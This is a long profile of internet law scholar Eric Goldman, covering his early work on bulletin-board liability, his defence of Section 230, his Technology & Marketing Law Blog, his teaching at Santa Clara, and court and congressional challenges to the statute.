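# Eric Goldman: Internet Law Scholar and Author of the Technology &amp; Marketing Law Blog

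## From UCLA to a professorship: the early career and the law it grew up with, 1988 to 2006

Eric Goldman is an American scholar of internet law. He is Professor of Law and Associate Dean for Research at Santa Clara University School of Law in California, where he also co-directs the Datta Center for High Tech Law. Lawyers and journalists know him best as a defender of Section 230, the 1996 US statute (47 U.S.C. § 230) under which online services are generally not liable for content that others supply. He has covered internet law rulings on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog since 2005. More recently, he has argued that regulation will ruin generative AI.

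Goldman's interest in the subject predates the statute. He took a BA in economics and business at UCLA in 1988, worked for two years as a real estate analyst in Los Angeles, and returned to UCLA for a joint law degree (JD) and MBA, which he completed in 1994. These dates come from his curriculum vitae (Goldman, 2025), which also lists his former surname, Schlachter, under which he published his early articles.

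Goldman got his first email account in the fall of 1991, when he started his business degree. "That's when my mind got blown," he recalled in *The Internet's Last True Believer*, a Santa Clara Magazine profile. The big commercial online services were too expensive for a student, but email led him to Usenet, a distributed network of discussion groups, and to bulletin board systems, computers that users reached by modem to post messages and trade files. There were few rules, and strangers talked to each other at length without being paid. Goldman traces his lasting enthusiasm to this discovery: "I felt like this was something worth fighting for."

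### The student paper

In 1984 the authorities arrested Thomas Tcimpidis, who ran a computer bulletin board in Los Angeles, because a user had posted stolen telephone card numbers on it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but some operators closed their boards anyway. By the early 1990s the United States had as many as 60,000 public and commercial boards with ten million users, but there was still no settled rule on when operators were legally responsible for what their users did.

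Goldman proposed one while still a student. Schlachter (1994), in *Cyberspace, the Free Market and the Free Marketplace of Ideas*, began with the older media. A newspaper chooses every article and is answerable for libels in all of them. A bookshop stocks thousands of works that its owner has never read, and is liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know of the libel. A telephone company must carry every call and is liable for almost none. Goldman treated these rules as points on a sliding scale: the more editorial control a business has, the more liability it bears for other people's words. (The journal lists the article as Schlachter (1993), and Goldman dates it to that year too, but a footnote cites press coverage of the January 1994 Northridge earthquake, so it cannot have reached readers before then.)

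A bulletin board has no single place on that scale because it has several functions. Its private email resembles the post, and its connections to outside networks resemble a telephone line. Its public message areas, where many people address many others, have no earlier equivalent. Goldman, who saw no need for new legislation, therefore wanted courts to consider each function separately, assess the operator's knowledge and control, and apply the existing rule for that degree of control.

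For public messages, operators would choose their legal position by how they moderated. Those who screened posts in advance, or deleted them by a subjective standard, would have a publisher's freedom and liability, while those who stepped in only after learning of harm would have the lighter liability of a bookshop. Removing off-topic posts would not count as editorial control. Even the WELL, a Californian board with a policy that users own their words, would have to remove posts its operators knew to be unlawful.

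Prodigy, a large commercial service owned by Sears and IBM, wanted a more generous liability rule. It promoted a family atmosphere and routinely removed messages it disliked, yet argued that it should be liable only for posts it endorsed. Goldman called this "control-without-liability" and rejected it on economic grounds. He argued that a service that decides which posts stay up can injure outsiders. If it never pays for those injuries, it will weigh only its own costs, and society will bear the rest.

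Critics had already warned that if liability depended on control, operators would be tempted to run their boards "blindly", since an operator who never looked could not be a publisher. Goldman replied that this fear "incorrectly presumes that the market will refuse to compensate" an operator for the extra risk, because users who want a well-kept board will pay for one. *Electronic Networks and Computer Bulletin Boards*, his essay from the spring of 1994, returns to the critics' assumption that existing law could not cope with bulletin boards and rejects it.

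The market reply is the weakest step in the argument. It works only if new boards can enter easily and operators depend mainly on their users for money, conditions Goldman set out in the article's conclusion. Operators must also be able to price the risk, but the size of a libel claim has little to do with a monthly subscription fee.

### Two rulings and the moderator's dilemma

When Goldman wrote, American courts had decided one important libel case involving an online service. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a publisher sued CompuServe over statements in *Rumorville USA*, a newsletter carried in its Journalism Forum. An outside firm wrote and uploaded the newsletter without giving CompuServe a chance to review it. A federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, likening it to a library or newsstand. As a distributor, it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel,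 and it did not.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* reached the opposite result. In October 1994, an unidentified user of Money Talk, Prodigy's board on investments, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud. The firm sued for $200 million. On May 24, 1995, Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, held that Prodigy was a publisher (Ain, 1995). He relied on Prodigy's public comparison of itself to a newspaper, its content guidelines, its software for screening offensive words, and the "Board Leaders" it engaged to enforce the guidelines, who could delete posts. Prodigy objected that it had long since stopped reviewing messages by hand and that users posted 60,000 a day. Ain answered that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability. A trial would still have to settle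 whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care (MediaLawLetter, 1995).

Before 1996, an online service that tried to moderate could face more liability than one that did not, a problem called the moderator's dilemma. Suppose that a user falsely writes that a named dentist reuses needles. Under *Cubby*, a forum operator that reads none of the posts is a distributor, and the dentist has no claim against it until the operator knows, or has reason to know, of the post. Another forum has rules, a word filter and volunteers, who deleted four hundred insults that week but missed this accusation. Under *Stratton Oakmont*, its operator is the publisher of the accusation. The user is liable in both cases, but the second operator could reduce its own risk by stopping moderation.

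Ain used Goldman's terms to answer the fear that networks would give up control of their boards, writing that it "incorrectly presumes that the market will refuse to compensate a network". The ruling cites the student paper, according to a Wired passage that Goldman reproduces in an official biography. This was the first appearance in case law of the best-known defender of Section 230, and it supported a decision that Section 230 was meant to undo. The paper probably had little effect on the outcome, because Ain introduced the point with "for the record" after he had already based his finding on Prodigy's own conduct.

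The facts of the two cases were more alike than the dentist example suggests. CompuServe also had a contractor who edited its forum to CompuServe's standards. The judge in *Cubby* treated that contractor as independent, whereas Ain found the Board Leader to be Prodigy's agent despite a clause in his contract denying any agency. Two years later, in *System Operator Liability*, a column for the trade magazine Boardwatch, Schlachter observed that by 1994 Prodigy was policing its boards much as its rivals did. He attributed the ruling against Prodigy partly to the company's old publicity.

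Both decisions came from trial courts, so neither bound other judges, but lawyers still had to plan for them. In the Boardwatch column, Goldman warned operators that automatic word filters might support a claim of editorial control, and told them to keep "subjective" standards out of their user agreements. Such advice would have led a cautious client to moderate less.

Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit in late October 1995, after Prodigy expressed regret. The firm also agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request that the court overturn its ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

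### Section 230 and its exceptions

Ain had also noted that Congress might soon preempt the state law he was applying. Congress was then debating the Communications Decency Act, a bill to keep online pornography from children. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a rival measure. Cox recounts in *Section 230* that it began as a separate bill opposing the Act and only later became an amendment to it. President Clinton signed the combined package on February 8, 1996.

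The key sentence, 26 words long, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". According to EFF, the digital rights group, this means that people are responsible for what they say online, but those who host or republish their speech are not. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. According to the legislative history, one of the section's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. The law now treats both operators in the dentist's case the same way. "You can try to moderate and fail, or you can not try at all," Goldman told Santa Clara Magazine.

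Few people celebrated Section 230's passage, because the Communications Decency Act also threatened internet companies with criminal penalties for material their users supplied. In *Reflections on Section 230’s Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, Goldman (2026) recalled executives who feared going to prison for simply running their services. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 standing. Goldman also disputes the idea that "Big Tech" lobbied for the section, since Google and Facebook did not yet exist. AOL did play a key role, and some of the section's odd vocabulary mirrors AOL's jargon.

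The section's scope was unclear. In the Boardwatch column of April 1997, Goldman asked whether it would survive if the rest of the Act were struck down, whether it covered a service that edited for reasons other than removing objectionable material, and whether it extended to copyright. He also spoke well of a different rule, under which an operator is liable if it knew or had reason to know of the harm. He thought this rule would spare operators ruinous liability "without permitting anarchy to reign on the Internet".

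*Zeran v. AOL* ruled out that middle course for the claims that Section 230 covers. An unknown AOL user had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran complained to AOL, received many angry calls, and sued AOL for acting too slowly. He lost in the district court in March 1997 and in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that November. The appeals judges held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects a service even after someone has complained. Otherwise, they reasoned, services would tend to delete whatever anyone objected to. The dentist can therefore write to either forum, explain that the accusation is false, and still have no claim against the operator if the post stays up. This reading leaves victims worse off, and it gives services much more protection than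 Goldman had proposed as a student, when he favored a duty to remove known libels.

The statute has no effect on federal criminal law, as Techdirt's *Why Is Wired So Focused On Misrepresenting Section 230?* points out in response to the claim that the law created a lawless zone. It also expressly excludes intellectual property claims, which answered the last of Goldman's 1997 questions. The moderator's dilemma therefore persisted in copyright after 1996. A service can be liable for a user's infringement if it profits directly from it and has the "right and ability to control" it, and plaintiffs could cite content moderation as proof of control. In 1998 Congress partly filled the gap with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which set up a notice-and-takedown scheme that lets a service avoid liability by removing material after a complaint. By Goldman's account, courts then took years to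 confirm that ordinary moderation did not increase a service's copyright risk.

### Practice, Epinions and Marquette

From 1994 to 2000, Goldman was an associate in the information technology group of Cooley Godward, a law firm in Palo Alto. He taught his first internet law course, then called Cyberspace Law, at the University of San Francisco in the spring of 1996. Some accounts date it to 1995–96, the same academic year. From 1997 to 2002, he taught the subject each spring as an adjunct at Santa Clara.

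In 2000, Goldman became general counsel of Epinions, a website where consumers reviewed products and shops. According to Santa Clara Magazine, he saw firsthand there how Section 230 gave companies the confidence to open a space to anyone.

A review site is a severe test of liability rules because much of what it publishes is criticism of businesses. Each harsh review gives some company a reason to complain, and the site usually can't check whether the review is true. If a complaint were enough to create liability, the easiest response would be to delete the review, and businesses could get criticism removed just by sending a letter. If moderation made the site a publisher, it would have to verify every review or stop removing the fakes. Under Section 230 as the *Zeran* court read it, the site can remove spam and abuse and leave up reviews that businesses dislike. A lawyer for a company that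 depends on this protection learns what it is for, though he is hardly neutral about its merits.

Goldman left Epinions in 2002 to become a full-time assistant professor at Marquette University Law School in Milwaukee. His courses included contracts, copyright, cyberlaw and software licensing, and he wrote about spam, software piracy, trademarks in online search and search engine bias. None of his articles from those years has Section 230 in its title. He started the blog in 2005 and moved to Santa Clara as an assistant professor in 2006.

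## The blog, teaching and institution-building at Santa Clara, 2005 to 2026

In the fall of 2004, two students in Goldman's internet law course at Marquette, Rex Holmes and Matt Goeden, asked him why he didn't have a blog. Goldman (2015) wrote in *Happy 10th Blogiversary!* that he took up the idea because law reviews need at least a year to publish an article, which is too slow for comment on a new ruling, and because reporters were quoting other people on subjects he knew well. Holmes, who had some experience as a web developer, built the site. The first post went up on February 8, 2005.

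At first, readers came mainly for topics other than Section 230. Goldman's *2005 Blog Year-in-Review* listed a guest's post on the file-sharing system BitTorrent as the most read, ahead of posts on Sony's copy-protection software and on adware.

In *Celebrating the Blog's 20th Blogiversary*, Goldman (2025) counted 4,488 posts, about 3,500 of them his own. At an average of 700 words each, his posts came to roughly 2.5 million words. He estimated two hours per post, or 7,000 hours, and raised the total to at least 10,000 to include editing guest posts, running the site and looking for new rulings. That is about a quarter of his professional time over the twenty years, assuming he worked 2,000 hours a year.

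This estimate is rough, and its assumptions err in opposite directions. Goldman laughs at the idea that he works only 2,000 hours a year, and a longer year would make the blog's share smaller. But his estimate leaves only 3,000 hours over two decades for everything except writing, and in 2015 he wrote that he spent at least an hour a day just reading database alerts. At 250 working days a year, that reading alone would take 5,000 hours over the same period. The two errors roughly cancel out. If he spent 12,000 hours on the blog and worked 2,500 hours a year, it would still account for about a quarter of his working time.

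Other people wrote the remaining posts. Venkat Balasubramani, who had competed with Goldman for cases to write about on a blog called Spamnotes, became a regular co-author in 2009 and contributed nearly 800 posts. Goldman also listed about 70 guests in *Blogiversary*, a ten-part anniversary series. Many were law professors, and none were paid. One guest, the Santa Clara copyright scholar Tyler Ochoa, had thought of starting his own blog but wrote 43 guest posts instead after hearing how many hours Goldman put in.

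### How a post works

Most posts are about court decisions. Goldman reads the ruling itself, never relying on press reports, and links to it where he can. He sometimes spends more than ten hours on a complex case. He skips the basics because most of his readers are academics or experienced lawyers. When Techdirt republished one of his posts as *Five Decisions Illustrate How Section 230 Is Fading Fast*, its editors warned readers about this. He does not claim to be neutral. In 2015 he acknowledged "defense-side inclinations" and said that he and Balasubramani often chided or mocked plaintiffs, some of whom responded with legal threats, which he was receiving at least once a quarter.

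By January 2026, Goldman had a backlog of Section 230 rulings dating from a trip to China the previous June. He cleared it with *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, which covered about 30 rulings in more than 7,000 words. Some got a sentence or two. After quoting a Louisiana court's reasons for rejecting Airbnb's challenge to rental rules in New Orleans, he added only "Oh come on." He gave more space to *United States v. EZ Lynk*, a case he already knew well.

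EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car's diagnostics port. Drivers use a phone app to download software called "tunes" from the company's online library and reprogram the car. Outside developers write the tunes. Some tunes are harmless, such as those that correct the speedometer after a change of tires, but many are "delete tunes", which disable the emissions controls. In 2021 the federal government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act, which bans the sale of "defeat devices". The company argued that Section 230 protected it because other people had written the software.

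A federal district judge agreed in March 2024 and dismissed the case. Goldman (2024), in *Section 230 Preempts Clean Air Act Lawsuit Over “Defeat Device” Apps*, began with the facts and said it is terrible that anyone uses such devices. He then went through the legal test element by element, quoting the judge's answer to each government argument, and ended with the implications. He considered the result obvious and called it "an embarrassing loss for the government". He also noted that the government could have avoided the Section 230 defense by bringing criminal charges.

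The government appealed, and in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025) the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, revived the suit. A company loses Section 230's protection if it "directly and materially" contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and the court held that the government had alleged enough to meet that test. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had previewed its system for two companies that later produced delete tunes. One of those companies helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook group, where drivers got help installing the tunes. The court inferred that EZ Lynk had "deliberately courted" the companies so that their software would work on its system.

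In his roundup entry, Goldman quoted both the allegations and the inference, then asked whether this isn't "what all app stores do". Stores give developers technical specifications, review their apps and decide which to carry. If that makes a store responsible for an unlawful app, any app store could be liable. Goldman suspected that the judges were reacting to how nasty defeat devices are and did not mean to doom app stores, but he called their treatment of Section 230 "sloppy".

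His criticism is stronger against the court's wording than against its result. Helping developers make compatible software is indeed normal, but an ordinary app store does not run a support group jointly with the maker of an illegal product. Goldman's short entry does not mention that the Second Circuit limited its holding to the allegations in the complaint, which later evidence might refute. It also omits that the court noted in its footnotes, without disagreeing, a ruling that Section 230 protected Apple when its App Store carried a malicious app.

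Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, welcomed the decision. In *Sanity Prevails* (2025), he argued that EZ Lynk had done far more than provide a neutral platform, and cited its patent application, which mentioned defeating emissions controls. But Goldman was not alone in expecting wider effects. In *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer*, lawyers at the firm Proskauer wrote that the opinion could matter in future cases on app stores, online marketplaces and generative AI.

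Between the two rulings, Goldman turned the case into an exam. In *Internet Law (Law 793) Final Exam* (2024), a user named Dylan uploads a defeat device to EZ Lynk's site. Another user, Kendall, renames the app, uploads it again and posts a fake review of the original. Students had 15 days and 3,000 words to analyze the contract, copyright, defamation and trademark problems. In *Internet Law (Law 793) Final Exam Sample Answer* (2024), Goldman explained that he had modeled the site's confusing notice of new terms on emails he had received about PayPal's terms. He also warned that Dylan's strong claims against Kendall were useless in practice because bringing them would mean confessing to a crime.

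### What changed in twenty years

Goldman's early posts were often just a paragraph or two. By 2025 they routinely passed 1,000 words and sometimes 3,000. The number of posts fell from more than 2,500 in the blog's first decade, counting those by other writers, to fewer than 2,000 in its second. In *Blogiversary*, Goldman said he had cut back on conference reports and on analysis of bills, which legislators tend to amend as soon as he has finished.

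He also stopped publishing Quick Links, a compilation of news items that were too long for a tweet but too short for a blog post. It went from monthly to quarterly to annual, and by then few of the items were still timely.

Most of Goldman's fellow legal bloggers eventually stopped blogging. In early 2007 he hosted a gathering of local legal bloggers that drew 45 people, the first of four. He told the Bar Association of San Francisco (2010) that blogging had "gone corporate", as law firms started blogs to rank higher in search results. In 2005 half a dozen or more bloggers might have argued over an important ruling. Twenty years later, Goldman was often the only blogger to write promptly about such a ruling, and people had already argued about it on social media before he finished reading the opinion.

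Traffic fell too. Goldman blames the loss of links from other blogs, poorer results from Google's search engine and the scattering of his Twitter audience, though he says these are guesses. His last explanation is that new subjects, "especially AI", have drawn interest away from the older topics of internet law, and he has not changed his coverage to follow them. He says he doesn't much care about the numbers.

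Goldman regrets that party politics takes up more of the blog than it used to. He is registered with neither party and says he had to look up whether an early target, a Utah legislator, was a Republican. He now regards Donald Trump and the MAGA movement as threats to the internet's existence, and objects to the laws on social media moderation that Florida and Texas passed after platforms removed Trump. He blames Democrats for the bill to ban TikTok and for a series of California laws. The TikTok ban also made him doubt the point of his work, because the Supreme Court upheld it and both the Biden and Trump administrations then disregarded it. In *Blogiversary*, Goldman (2025) asked what law he was supposed to teach if the government ignored the statute.

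Goldman's blog depends on the kind of legal protection he writes about. It carries readers' comments. Its host and the host's suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business, could drop it if they became liable for what he writes, and Amazon has already received repeated complaints. Goldman expects to turn comments off by 2035. He also expects to drop the advertisements, which once brought in more than $600 a year and now earn about $100, because a court could treat a site with ads as commercial and give it weaker legal defenses. He thinks he will be writing more about AI by then, unless regulation has put an end to AI.

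Goldman was still blogging in 2026. In March, he complained in *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More* that cases were arriving "faster than I can blog them" (Goldman, 2026). In April, he posted *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, about a case between Massachusetts and Meta (Goldman, 2026).

### Teaching and research at Santa Clara

At Santa Clara, Goldman directed and later co-directed the High Tech Law Institute, the law school's technology law program. The institute was renamed the Datta Center for High Tech Law early in 2026 after a gift from an alumna, Mita Datta, according to the center's *Latest Updates, Insights & Stories*. A board of lawyers, retired judges and industry figures advises it. The members listed in the High Tech Law Institute's *Mission Statement* include Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, a graduate of the school,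 and a representative of Amazon. The center added a specialization in AI law in the fall of 2026.

Goldman was also the first supervisor of the school's Privacy Law Certificate, which Santa Clara University (2014) announced as one of the first in the country. Local employers needed people with privacy training. By 2008, other technology companies were hiring away eBay's privacy staff almost as fast as eBay could train them. Students take a course in privacy law and at least four electives. The electives listed in Santa Clara Law's *Privacy Law Certificate Requirements* now include AI governance and a class on how engineers, businesspeople and lawyers communicate. In 2023, Bloomberg Law named the certificate one of the country's ten most innovative law programs, according to Santa Clara Law's *Privacy Law Certificate* page.

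His teaching reaches other schools through two casebooks, collections of edited rulings for law students. He has published one on internet law since 2010 and co-authored one on advertising and marketing law since 2012. Goldman's *2025 Internet Law* has 417 pages and costs $10 as a PDF with no copy protection, which is very cheap for a law textbook. At least one course at Arizona State University has required an earlier edition.

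Much of Goldman's research has little to do with Section 230. By 2022 he was lecturing on emojis as legal evidence and on what he calls the "SAD Scheme". He argues that courts need to see the picture each party saw, because phones and apps display the same emoji differently. An emoji can decide a case, as when a Canadian court found that a farmer had accepted a contract to sell flax by replying with a thumbs-up.

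SAD stands for "Schedule A Defendants", after the list of names a trademark owner attaches to a complaint. Goldman argues that trademark owners abuse court procedure by suing many online sellers at once, under seal, and having a judge freeze their accounts before they can respond. One reader, whose anniversary letter to him appears in Goldman's *Blogiversary*, sold handmade Betty Boop earrings from Australia as a hobby. Lawyers had her Etsy shop closed during the Covid lockdowns, let it reopen months later, then had it closed again along with her PayPal account. She learned from the blog what was happening to her.

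### Content moderation as a profession

In February 2018 Goldman helped organize a conference at which companies discussed how they moderate content on a large scale. He also convened a workshop on online free speech for academics and advocates. According to Santa Clara Magazine, meetings before the conference led to the Santa Clara Principles, an influential set of guidelines for content moderation. Under the principles, services should be open about their decisions, state clearly what they prohibit and let users appeal. Unlike Section 230, the principles are voluntary, and they set higher standards for services than the statute does.

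Two years later Goldman helped found the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a nonprofit for people who write and enforce services' rules, work the industry calls "trust and safety". He also helped found its sister organization, the Trust & Safety Foundation Project. His article *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021) argues that services have many options besides removing a post or closing an account, such as adding a warning or showing the post to fewer people.

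### Evidence of influence

The American Bar Association's magazine put the blog in its "Blawg Hall of Fame", and in 2019 Santa Clara gave Goldman its highest award for scholarship. According to the official biography Goldman wrote, judges in four federal appeals circuits and on four state supreme courts have cited his work, though a citation does not necessarily mean the judge agreed with him.

In *Blogiversary Celebration Part 2* (2015), Goldman reported finding 267 references to the blog in Westlaw's database of legal articles and treatises. Some were to posts by Balasubramani and other guests, but he was fairly sure the blog had received more academic citations than anything else he had done.

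Journalists and industry lawyers also use his work. Wired has called him "journalists’ go-to source on all things Section 230". In litigation over casino-style apps, the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice (2023) cited two of his articles in a brief. When a judge let part of the case proceed, MediaPost asked him to comment for its article *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*.

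Goldman has also published many tributes from readers. Most of these readers wrote in to celebrate an anniversary, so they are a friendly sample, and some work for companies he tends to side with. A lawyer who often represents Google reads the blog to follow cases that his own alerts miss. Praise from competitors and opponents is better evidence. James Grimmelmann, who edits a rival internet law casebook, called the blog his best source of cases to teach. A doctoral student quoted in Goldman's *Blogiversary* usually starts with the opposite view but reads him because he combines "the zeal of a fanatic with a deep commitment to providing reasons".

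## The defence of Section 230, and its losses in Congress and the courts

Goldman (2019), in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment*, argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution, would replace only part of the protection Section 230 provides. He was replying to some legal scholars who regard the statute as largely redundant. They think the First Amendment would defeat most of the same lawsuits, so Congress could cut the statute back with little harm. Goldman (2020), in *How Section 230 Enhances the First Amendment*, restated his point for a policy audience, arguing that the Constitution sets a minimum of protection for speech and Congress can add to it.

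The First Amendment is a strong defense against defamation claims but little or no defense against some other claims. Section 230 bars any claim that rests on a user's post, whether the plaintiff calls it negligence, false advertising or interference with a contract, unless one of the statute's exceptions applies. It also covers a user's advertisement or marketplace listing as fully as a political opinion, while the Constitution gives truthful advertising less protection and false advertising almost none.

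Knowledge matters most in practice. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if he did not know what was in it. This did not protect a bookseller who knew, and a distributor who knows that material is libellous is not protected either. Under Section 230, as *Zeran* established, knowledge is irrelevant. Without the statute, defamation law would become a notice-and-takedown system.

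Goldman concedes that comparing Section 230 with the First Amendment is partly guesswork for defamation, because Congress passed the statute so early that courts never worked out how the First Amendment applies to libel in user-generated content. But even if both defenses always produced the same winner, he would prefer the statute because it ends the case sooner.

### A car dealer sues a review site

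Suppose a customer writes on a small review site that a car dealer sold her a flood-damaged car as new. The dealer says this is false and sues the site for $1 million.

Under Section 230, the site must show that it runs an online service, that someone else wrote the review, and that the suit treats the site as the review's publisher. All three are usually clear from the dealer's own complaint, so the judge can dismiss the case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The dealer can still sue the customer. Goldman cites a study by Engine, a group that advocates for startups, which estimated that a Section 230 defense costs at least $15,000 if the case ends before discovery.

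Without the statute, the site would rely on the First Amendment. The dealer would allege that the site knew the review was false because the dealer had written to it. A judge can't reject that allegation without evidence, so the case would go to discovery, and the minimum cost would rise to $100,000. The site would have to defend a statement about a car it never saw, perhaps without the customer's help.

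If the site's lawyers put its chance of winning at 95 percent, the expected loss is 5 percent of $1 million, or $50,000. Legal fees bring the expected cost to at least $150,000, so settling for anything less would be rational. Goldman's own example is a $100 million claim, where a 5 percent chance of losing means an expected loss of $5 million. He adds that a plaintiff's lawyer could bring twenty such cases, lose nineteen and still make a profit.

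Deleting the review when the dealer's first letter arrives costs even less. Legal scholars call it "collateral censorship" when a service removes lawful speech to avoid the cost of defending it.

Section 230 doesn't make a defense cheap, however, since even $15,000 is far more than a review is worth to the site. The statute works mainly because the dealer's lawyer expects to lose and never sues, so the site can ignore the letter. Goldman resists even small exceptions because each one gives the lawyer a reason to sue.

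He acknowledges in a footnote that if judges dismiss cases early, some plaintiffs will lose because they never got to see the evidence that would have proved their claims. The Fourth Circuit's 2009 ruling in *Nemet Chevrolet v. Consumeraffairs.com*, which he cites for the value of early dismissal, illustrates the problem. The dealership could not match some of the reviews to its sales records and alleged that the site had invented them. The court dismissed the case because the dealership had offered too little to support its suspicion, though only discovery could have proved the suspicion correct.

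### Small services and one national rule

Goldman also values Section 230 because it sets one national standard. Defamation, privacy and unfair competition laws differ from state to state, and without preemption a service might follow the strictest state's law everywhere. He noted the objection that federal appeals courts already interpret the statute differently, and later rulings have strengthened that objection.

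Goldman's political argument for Section 230 is that it helps competition. In *Want to Kill Facebook and Google?*, Goldman (2019) told readers who dislike both companies that keeping Section 230 was their best hope. He thinks people angry at the largest companies have turned against a law that those companies' challengers need more. A large company can survive a long lawsuit, while a small one may not. Veoh, a competitor of YouTube, faced copyright claims, which Section 230 does not cover. It ran out of money before the courts confirmed that it had done nothing unlawful.

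The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, agrees and says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has repeatedly called for repeal. Zuckerberg's 2021 proposal to Congress was narrower than that. It would have let services keep the immunity only if they had systems for removing unlawful content, a condition that would suit a company that already had them. Small services may need Section 230 more, but large ones plainly benefit from it too, and Meta has relied on it in thousands of lawsuits.

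### FOSTA

In November 2017, Goldman testified before a House subcommittee against a bill to remove some of Section 230's protection in sex-trafficking cases. He warned that it would bring back the moderator's dilemma by tying liability to what a service knows. Congress passed the bill, known as FOSTA, in 2018. It exposed services to state prosecutions and federal civil suits over sex trafficking, and several of its exceptions depend on the service's state of mind.

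Some services closed or dropped features, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. In *Dear President Biden* (2021), Goldman told the incoming administration that FOSTA had reduced efforts to rescue trafficking victims, harmed sex workers and removed valuable speech, as experts had warned Congress it would. The closures support his prediction about how services would react. His claim in the 2019 article that FOSTA "almost certainly" did not help victims needs more evidence, because the supporting footnote cites only a post on his own blog.

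### The case for reform

Law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, who have advised lawmakers of both parties, focus on the victims of online abuse. Most businesses can be held liable if they fail to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Citron and Franks argue that Section 230 removes that reason, even for services that could easily stop the abuse.

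Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend, for example, created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick complained repeatedly, but the profiles kept appearing. When he sued Grindr, the courts dismissed the case, largely because of Section 230. He could still have sued his former boyfriend, but that would not have made Grindr act, and the man was already ignoring a restraining order.

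Citron and Franks also argue that limiting the immunity does not always reduce speech. They say that some online activity, such as arranging a gun sale, is hard to describe as speech, and that harassment drives its targets offline. In 2017 Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a legal commentator, proposed that a service keep its immunity only if it takes reasonable steps against unlawful uses.

Goldman had made a similar economic argument against Prodigy as a student, but in 2019 he replied to Citron and Wittes that a reasonableness test "would destroy Section 230". Whether a service acted reasonably is a question of fact, so the car dealer would allege that the review site had checked its reviews carelessly, and the case would go to discovery. Goldman would rather have Congress pass a federal anti-SLAPP law, which would let judges quickly dismiss meritless suits over speech. He does not deny that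 people get hurt, and in *Statement of Prof. Eric Goldman* (2020), written for a Justice Department workshop, he called the statute's costs "real" before listing its benefits.

The reply is convincing for review sites, where a vague duty would lead them to delete honest criticism. It is weaker for cases like Herrick's, where nobody defends the profiles and the service has had repeated warnings. A duty limited to one clearly defined kind of abuse would threaten much less lawful speech than a general duty of care.

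Congress passed a rule of that kind in 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires services to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Goldman reads it as a notice-and-takedown scheme that "apparently overrides Section 230". He knows from copyright law that services often remove lawful material after a complaint, and he has reason to expect the same here. Franks' own organization, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, welcomed the criminal provision but warned that the takedown rule could be misused.

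### Recommendations: *Gonzalez* and *Anderson*

The Supreme Court had its first chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State terrorists killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Goldman joined other internet law scholars in an amicus brief supporting Google. In May 2023 the Court declined to rule on Section 230 because the family's complaint seemed too weak to succeed regardless of Section 230, leaving the law on recommendations unsettled.

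The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took up the question in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression. From this, the Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 did not protect because the law covers only information from others.

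Goldman wrote in February 2026 that the ruling "functionally repealed" the statute in the Third Circuit, because any service that qualifies for First Amendment protection can no longer qualify for Section 230. The holding is narrower than that, since the judges stressed that TikTok had recommended the video without any request from Nylah and suggested that a search result might be different. But their reasoning is hard to limit to unrequested recommendations, because a review site that puts the "most helpful" reviews first is also choosing what its readers see.

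### Design claims and Massachusetts

In a design claim, plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by arguing that the service itself caused the harm. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, alleging that it had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The claim did not depend on the content of any post.

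Massachusetts sued Meta, alleging that the company had designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively and had misled the public about its safety. On April 10, 2026, the state's highest court held unanimously that Section 230 did not bar the suit. According to the passages that Goldman quotes, the statute bars only claims that seek to hold a service liable for harm from the content of other people's posts. Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay affect how long people see posts, but the state's claim was "indifferent as to the content published". The deception claims concerned Meta's own statements.

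Goldman sees no difference between choosing posts and choosing how to present them, just as a newspaper makes one editorial decision when it prints a story on its front page under a large headline. He also asks what users could be addicted to, if not the content. He wrote that if the court's distinction holds, "Section 230 is dead", because every plaintiff will sue over presentation instead of content.

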